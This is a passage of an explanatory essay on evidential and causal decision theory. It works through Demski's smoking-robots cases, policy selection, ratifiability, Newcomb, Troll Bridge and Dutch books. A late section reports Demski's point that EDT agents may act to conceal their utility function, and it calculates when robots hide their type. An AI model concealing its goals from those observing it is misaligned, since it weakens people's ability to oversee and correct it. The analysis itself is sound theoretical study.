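The robot can choose the act for each type separately, so the best policy includes the best act for each type, as judged by the robot's own utility function. A smoke-lover may choose badly for non-smoke-lovers, but because it is a smoke-lover, only the act it chose for smoke-lovers takes effect, and that choice is good.

The plan has to be binding. If a CDT smoke-lover in the reversed-payoff case could reconsider when the time came to smoke, it would calculate -40 from its unchanged beliefs and abstain.

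### A plan can be evidence too

An EDT robot does not hold the probabilities fixed, so its choice of plan can affect how likely it thinks it is to be a smoke-lover. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a similar effect in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They find two ways to extend EDT to agents that act repeatedly. An agent can condition on its next action alone, or on its whole future policy, which they describe as "the kind of agent I am".

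In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Later it may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting, but petting the kitten is a sign of having the parasite. Both kinds of EDT agent would refuse to pet the kitten. The agent that conditions on its next action still goes to the doctor first. The agent that conditions on its policy does not go, because it takes its planned refusal as evidence that it is healthy.

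Suppose that 20% of people have the parasite, and that 80% of those who have it would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among people who would refuse, about 6% have the parasite. If the side effects lower utility by 10 and going to the doctor lowers it by 1, the visit is worthwhile at a 20% chance of having the parasite, where the expected harm is 2, but not at 6%, where it is about 0.6. The agent therefore skips a useful treatment because it would refuse to pet a kitten, even though it may never meet one.

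Everitt and colleagues also prove that CDT has no corresponding second version, because intervening on future acts provides no evidence about the present. Their proof covers only policies that depend on what the agent has done and observed, so a policy that depends on a hidden type could still help the CDT smoke-lover above.

For an EDT smoke-lover in the smoking-robots case, the three policies have these values:

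EU_EDT(never smoke) = -100 × P(L | this policy)

EU_EDT(always smoke) = 10 - 100 × P(L | this policy)

EU_EDT(smoke only if a smoke-lover) = -90 × P(L | this policy)

If robots explore each policy equally rarely, the balance is like the one Demski found for single acts. Smoke-lovers choose the policy of always smoking 1.5 times as often as non-smoke-lovers choose it by accident, and the type-dependent policy 1.25 times as often. The probability of being a smoke-lover is therefore 0.6 given the first policy and about 0.56 given the second, and all three policies are worth about -50. Nearly every smoke-lover adopts the policy of never smoking and loses 10, even though a better policy was available.

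Choosing a policy in advance works better in the reversed-payoff case. An EDT smoke-lover values the type-dependent policy at 10 × P(L | this policy), which is above zero however weak the evidence is, and values never smoking at 0. The smoke-lovers therefore smoke, which removes the equilibrium where EDT robots choosing single acts could get stuck abstaining.

An updateless EDT agent could also condition on something narrower than its choice of policy. *Conditioning on Conditionals* considers an agent that conditions on performing a certain act if it makes a certain observation, and shows several ways to calculate this. For the robots, the observation is the robot's type. Suppose that being a smoke-lover and smoking are independent, each with a probability of 1/2. One method treats "smoke if a smoke-lover" as ruling out smoke-lovers that abstain. Three equally likely combinations remain,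 and only one includes a smoke-lover, so the probability of being one falls to 1/3, and merely making a plan for smoke-lovers seems to make the robot less likely to be one.

The post favours a method that leaves this probability at 1/2 and changes only how smoke-lovers behave. A robot with U_L then plans to smoke as a smoke-lover in both cases, because smoking gives it -90 rather than -100 in the smoking-robots case and 10 rather than 0 in the reversed-payoff case. But the method gets the smoking-robots case right by holding the robot's type fixed, as CDT does. The post also notes that such an agent believes it can never change the probability of its own observations. This seems wrong in Transparent Newcomb, where the predictor decides what the agent will see by working out how it would respond.

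### Whose utility, and what can the policy read?

The table shows what smoke-lovers do when there are equal numbers of each type. The EDT row assumes that robots condition on their choice of a policy.

| Who chooses the policy | Policies cannot consult the type | Policies can consult the type |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, using each robot's own utility function | Smoke in the smoking-robots case, abstain in the reversed-payoff case | Smoke in both cases |
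| CDT robot, using its own | Smoke in the smoking-robots case, abstain in the reversed-payoff case | Smoke in both cases |
| EDT robot, using its own | Almost always abstain in the smoking-robots case, smoke in the other if other smoke-lovers do | Almost always abstain in the smoking-robots case, smoke in the other |

Demski's claim that updateless EDT fails is therefore correct for a robot that chooses with its own utility function, even if policies can depend on the robot's type. The claim is false for a designer who follows EDT and cares about both types. The designer's choice applies to every robot produced, so it gives no evidence about any particular robot's type, and EDT and CDT recommend the same policy.

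The designer's standpoint is in a sense the more ignorant standpoint that Demski could not find, since the designer chooses a policy before any robot has a utility function. But a robot cannot adopt this standpoint just by forgetting something. A smoke-lover's decision module ranks policies by U_L, and nothing in U_L gives it a reason to care what a non-smoke-lover would want. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski suggests that the parts of a single agent should at least reject a policy if another would be better for some of them and worse for none. The type-dependent policy passes this test in both cases, but a robot would need a reason to count the other type's preferences as part of its own purpose.

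## Does the problem disappear when agents know themselves better?

The robots don't know their own type because Demski designed them that way. In October 2017 he asked whether this ignorance could also arise in an agent that wasn't badly designed. The question matters because EDT and CDT can disagree only if the agent doesn't observe some cause of its own decision.

### Natural sources of self-ignorance

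Demski's simplest candidate is a cosmic ray that changes the result of an agent's decision calculation. In an example from the comments on his later post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, going left is worth 0, going right is worth -10, and being hit by a ray subtracts 1,000. The chance of a hit is one in a million, and the agent explores one time in a billion. If a hit always sends the agent right, about 999 out of every 1,000 right turns follow a hit. EDT therefore values going right at about -1,009, while CDT values it at about -10.

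Both agents go left, so the difference does no harm here. But when a CDT agent evaluates going right, it still puts the chance of a cosmic ray hit at one in a million, so it may not recognise its own strange behaviour as evidence of a hit. This makes the cosmic ray example a poor argument for CDT.

Sam Eisenstat suggested to Demski that an agent might instead be unsure whether its own logic is consistent. In an example called Troll Bridge, a troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good. It reasons that if it could also prove that crossing is disastrous, its logic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, this reasoning gives the agent an actual proof that crossing is disastrous, so it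 does not cross.

This looks like a mistake, because the agent treats crossing as if it could make the logic inconsistent. If we regard consistency as a hidden cause of the agent's decision, like a robot's type, CDT-style reasoning would hold it fixed and avoid the error. Demski took the example seriously but wasn't sure it could arise in practice. Eisenstat also had a version with probabilities, but it is incompatible with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

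The commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* who offered the mission example thought that an EDT agent would sometimes attempt the mission without running the computation first. Demski replied that EDT conditions on the agent's own action. People often imagine that EDT would wag a dog's tail to make the dog happy, but there is no reason to expect the dog to be happy when the agent is the one wagging its tail. In the mission example, the agent likewise conditions on attempting the mission without the computation. When it does this while exploring, it succeeds half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (-1,000) = -450, so it prefers to run the computation.

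The commenter accepted that the example had confused the agent's act with its computation. They still thought that EDT and CDT could differ only for an agent that can't access its internal state just before it decides, and they considered such an agent badly designed. Demski found this plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good account of what causal diagrams should look like when an agent is uncertain about logic.

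### Why self-knowledge makes the theories agree

Later that month, Demski gave a proof that EDT and CDT agree under certain conditions. The proof is a version of the tickle defence in which the agent only has to know how likely it is to perform each act, and doesn't have to notice a desire. Causal decision theorists had used ratifiability to defend CDT against cases such as Murder Lesion, and Demski realised that a similar condition could defend EDT.

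The proof represents a decision problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and arrows with probabilities attached. One variable, D, is the agent's decision. It is a mixed strategy, which gives each act a probability. Another variable, A, is the act the agent actually performs. Demski makes these assumptions:

1. *Shared model.* Both theories use the same network. CDT reads the arrows as causes, while EDT uses only the probabilities.
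2. *Maximisation.* An agent gives an act more than the minimum probability only if no other act has a higher expected utility.
3. *Exploration.* Every act has at least a small probability ε, so that EDT can evaluate it.
4. *Ratifiability.* The agent knows its mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts.
5. *Implementability.* The decision D is the only direct cause of the act A.

Let d be the agent's strategy. The proof is then short:

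1. By ratifiability, EDT values an act at E(U | a, d), and CDT values it at E(U | do(a), d).
2. By implementability, anything that influences the act does so through D. Once the agent knows D, its act is no further evidence about the causes of D.
3. Conditioning on the act therefore changes only the probabilities of things the act can influence, and intervening changes them in the same way.
4. So the two expected utilities are equal for every act.
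5. Maximisation then allows exactly the same strategies under both theories.

Demski's robots satisfy implementability, because a robot's type affects its act only through its decision, and exploration is random. They violate ratifiability because smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers have different strategies, so a robot that doesn't know its type doesn't know its strategy.

Suppose we tell each robot its strategy, again with equal numbers of each type and an exploration rate of 1%. In the smoking-robots case, suppose first that both types smoke only when exploring. A smoke-lover can't infer its type from this strategy, so it values smoking at -40 and abstaining at -50 and decides to smoke. If smoke-lovers instead smoke 99% of the time, a smoke-lover that knows its strategy also knows its type. It expects -90 from smoking and -100 from abstaining, so it keeps smoking, and EDT no longer makes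 its mistake.

In the reversed-payoff case, however, a smoke-lover that knows its strategy can still miss the 10 it would gain by smoking, even though EDT and CDT now agree. If both types smoke only when exploring, a smoke-lover that knows this still gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover. Both theories then value smoking at -40, so all the robots keep abstaining. If smoke-lovers smoke 99% of the time, they know their type and choose to keep smoking under either theory.

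The argument also works when the agent knows itself only approximately. In Demski's second version, the agent knows only that its strategy is close to a particular one. Its act can then provide only a little evidence about its causes, and the difference between the two theories shrinks as the agent's self-knowledge improves.

One reader objected that an EDT agent might compare mixed strategies instead of acts. Its choice of strategy would then be evidence about the causes of D, as in ordinary EDT. This would bring back the problem we saw with policies, where a smoke-lover avoids a good policy because adopting it is a bad sign. Demski answered that an agent that already knows its strategy gives all other strategies a probability of zero, so it cannot condition on them. He later added that this reasoning was much too quick.

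### Why EDT then takes both boxes

The same conditions change what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's mixed strategy but can't foresee the random draws that select an act. It fills the closed box if the agent is more likely to take one box than two.

An EDT agent that knows it takes both boxes 99% of the time is sure that the closed box is empty, so it expects nothing from taking one box and 1,000 from taking both. An agent that knows it takes one box 99% of the time is sure that the million is there, so it expects 1,000,000 from taking one box and 1,001,000 from taking both. One-boxing is therefore unstable, and the agent ends up taking both boxes and getting 1,000. For similar reasons, an EDT agent would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the copy used different random draws.

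Agreement with CDT has a serious drawback here, since EDT loses the million that one-boxers usually count in its favour. Demski accepts this loss because he thinks these problems call for other methods, such as choosing a policy in advance. In *CDT=EDT?*, the introduction to his posts on the subject, he claims only that the theories agree in the cases that should be of primary interest.

EDT and CDT still disagree if the predictor can also foresee the random draws. An EDT agent then finds the million every time it explores by taking one box, so it prefers to take one box. CDT still recommends taking both. Demski responded with a rule he called the Law of Logical Causality, under which an agent must treat an event as an effect of its act if conditioning on the event changes the probability it gives to that act. A CDT agent that follows this law treats the perfect prediction as an effect of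 its choice, so it takes one box.

The law causes a problem in Troll Bridge. In the comments, Demski agreed with a reader that the agent would have to treat the consistency of its logic as an effect of its act, which is the mistake that first made the example look like an argument for CDT.

### Does a decision fully control the act?

In 2018, Demski returned to his assumptions in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*. By then Jessica Taylor had developed a form of EDT that doesn't need real exploration. To evaluate an act the agent never performs, it considers hypothetical agents that perform the act with smaller and smaller probabilities and takes the limit. Demski thought her results also showed that the self-knowledge he had assumed was possible.

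He considers implementability the shakiest assumption, because it is easy to describe cases that violate it. He argues that such cases usually get the causal structure wrong. An agent that learns by experiment would see the other causes of its act change along with the act, so they would look like effects to the agent.

We can test this defence on the earlier example, in which a lesion takes control of one carrier in ten and makes that person smoke. Of 1,000 people, 500 have the lesion, and smoking is again worth 10 and cancer -100. The lesion is then a direct cause of smoking, so implementability fails. If everyone the lesion doesn't control abstains, all the smokers have the lesion, and smoking looks like a cause of cancer. If those people instead smoke half the time as an experiment, 275 of the 500 carriers smoke, compared with 250 of the 500 non-carriers. About 52% of smokers and 47%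 of abstainers then have the lesion. This gap is smaller than the 10 percentage points that would make an EDT agent abstain, so EDT recommends smoking.

In this example, EDT favours smoking if people choose to smoke more than about 22% of the time. The lesion therefore looks like an effect of smoking only if experiments are rare. If experiments are rare, EDT abstains for a bad reason, and the Law of Logical Causality would make CDT do the same.

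We can calculate what each theory recommends even when the lesion affects a person's reasoning. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* would call such a lesion ill-defined, because the person might be unable to carry out some strategies, or able to do so only some of the time, but real agents can have the same limits.

Another commenter objected to implementability, using the example of two copies of a deterministic agent that are far apart, have the same information and must each choose an act. Each copy should expect the other to choose as it does, but the two acts can't each cause the other. Demski replied that by CDT he means a version with logical causality, in which an agent controls what a perfect copy does. This makes the theories agree partly by changing what counts as a cause. Someone who thinks an agent can't influence a distant copy would not recognise this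 version as CDT.

### Wrong predictions and losing bets

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) gives a different reason for the theories to agree. He proposes that an agent that learns should not be able to systematically correct its predictions about its own acts. His example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move first. The agent always gets 0, but CDT calculates that the other move would have won 1, so the agent keeps expecting 1/2 from each move. If the agent could instead decline to play and get 1/4, it would do better to predict correctly that playing gets it 0, because it would then decline.

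In the smoking-robots case, this principle counts against the robot that chose well. CDT smoke-lovers expect -40 from smoking, but all of them get -90. With an exploration rate of 1%, if they corrected their predictions using the records of all CDT robots, they would find that 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers are destroyed. They would then expect -89 from smoking and -1 from abstaining, so they would abstain, which is EDT's mistake. If they used only the records of smoke-lovers, they would expect -90 from smoking and -100 from abstaining, so they would smoke. The principle therefore helps only if a robot knows its type, because otherwise it can't tell which records apply to it.

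*Dutch-Booking CDT* shows how wrong predictions can lose an agent money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In Demski's example, Death in Damascus, an agent must stay in a city or leave, and Death has predicted its choice and is waiting where it will be. A CDT agent that is equally likely to stay or leave thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping, so as part of its choice it will pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. Once it has acted, it realises that it won't survive, and it accepts 0.5 in return for paying 3 if it does. Together, the two bets lose it 0.5 whether or not it survives.

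The same bets exploit a CDT smoke-lover in the smoking-robots case. While deciding, the robot thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving, so it buys the bet. After smoking, it thinks its chance is only 1%, so it sells the bet back and loses 0.5. The bookmaker can make the stakes arbitrarily large. Smoking was still the better act, so the bets show that the robot ignored relevant evidence, not that it should have abstained.

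A commenter objected that the method fails in the cosmic-ray example. The bookmaker must make going right attractive enough to choose in order to exploit the agent's opinion about it. But then the agent goes right for an ordinary reason, and its act is no longer evidence that a cosmic ray hit it. Demski suggested much smaller bets that pay out only if the agent goes right and has been hit. These bets would exploit an EDT agent as well, since an agent evaluating going left gives no weight to the possibility that it goes right. Demski has since replaced the post with a revised version of the argument.

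He also notes that both arguments apply only to acts that an agent keeps performing, because neither experience nor bets can correct its opinion of an act it never performs. In XOR blackmail, for example, EDT pays and CDT refuses, and both predict the results of their own acts correctly. He had already become less confident in his original proof after a discussion of this case, which the proof's framework can't represent.

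### What the robots would learn by watching themselves

Demski doubts that advanced AI systems will face permanent barriers to introspection. His robots can't introspect, but they could still learn from their own behaviour. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he warns that this may be difficult, since EDT agents sometimes have a reason to act in ways that conceal their utility function. He doesn't calculate how much difference this makes.

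Suppose robots get repeated chances to smoke before the hunter comes, remember what they did, and know how often each type smokes. There are again equal numbers of each type, and the exploration rate is 1%. CDT smoke-lovers smoke 99% of the time in the smoking-robots case, so after smoking once, a robot is already 99% sure that it is a smoke-lover.

EDT robots learn far more slowly if they consider only one chance to smoke at a time. A smoke-lover smokes about once in 67 rounds. Each time it smokes, the probability it assigns to being a smoke-lover rises by about 0.1, the difference at which smoking and abstaining are equally attractive. But each round of abstaining lowers that probability by a little over 0.001, so the 66 rounds in between cancel about 0.08 of the rise. A typical smoke-lover would need roughly a thousand rounds or more to become 90% sure of its type. If robots explored a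 tenth as often, learning would take about ten times as long.

CDT has the worse problem in the reversed-payoff case, because both types of CDT robot smoke only when exploring and so never learn anything about their type from their behaviour.

| | Smoking-robots case | Reversed-payoff case |
|---|---|---|
| CDT smoke-lover | Learns its type in about one round | Never learns it |
| EDT smoke-lover | Needs about a thousand rounds or more | Learns in about one round if smoke-lovers smoke, otherwise never |

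An EDT robot that plans ahead does better in the smoking-robots case. Once it is sure it is a smoke-lover, it has no more bad news to avoid, so it will smoke at every later chance. If it has six chances, smoking now leads to a total benefit of 60, so a third of smoke-lovers smoke immediately, as they would for a single act worth 60. With more than ten chances, the total benefit exceeds the loss from being destroyed, and all the smoke-lovers smoke in the first round. With five or fewer, they hardly smoke. A robot therefore has the strongest incentive to hide its type when it has few chances left or doesn't look ahead.

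A quicker way to learn would be to read the hunter's list. Suppose robots have one chance to smoke and may look at the list first. A robot that looks will smoke if its number is on the list and abstain if it isn't. If looking gave no evidence of a robot's type, a smoke-lover would value it at -45, compared with -50 for abstaining without looking. A non-smoke-lover would value looking at -50.5, because it might find its number on the list and then smoke, which it dislikes. Only smoke-lovers want to look, so wanting to look is evidence that a robot is a smoke-lover and therefore on the list. As a result, EDT smoke-lovers almost never look.

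David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and the description fits a robot that avoids a list the hunter has already read. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about EDT but think his example, Newcomb's problem, does not support the complaint.

CDT smoke-lovers in the smoking-robots case don't need the list, because they smoke without it. In the reversed-payoff case, a CDT smoke-lover assigns a value of 5 to looking and 0 to abstaining, so it looks, finds its number and smokes. An EDT smoke-lover does the same. The chance to look therefore solves the problem for CDT, but EDT smoke-lovers in the smoking-robots case would still do badly unless someone showed them the list without being asked.
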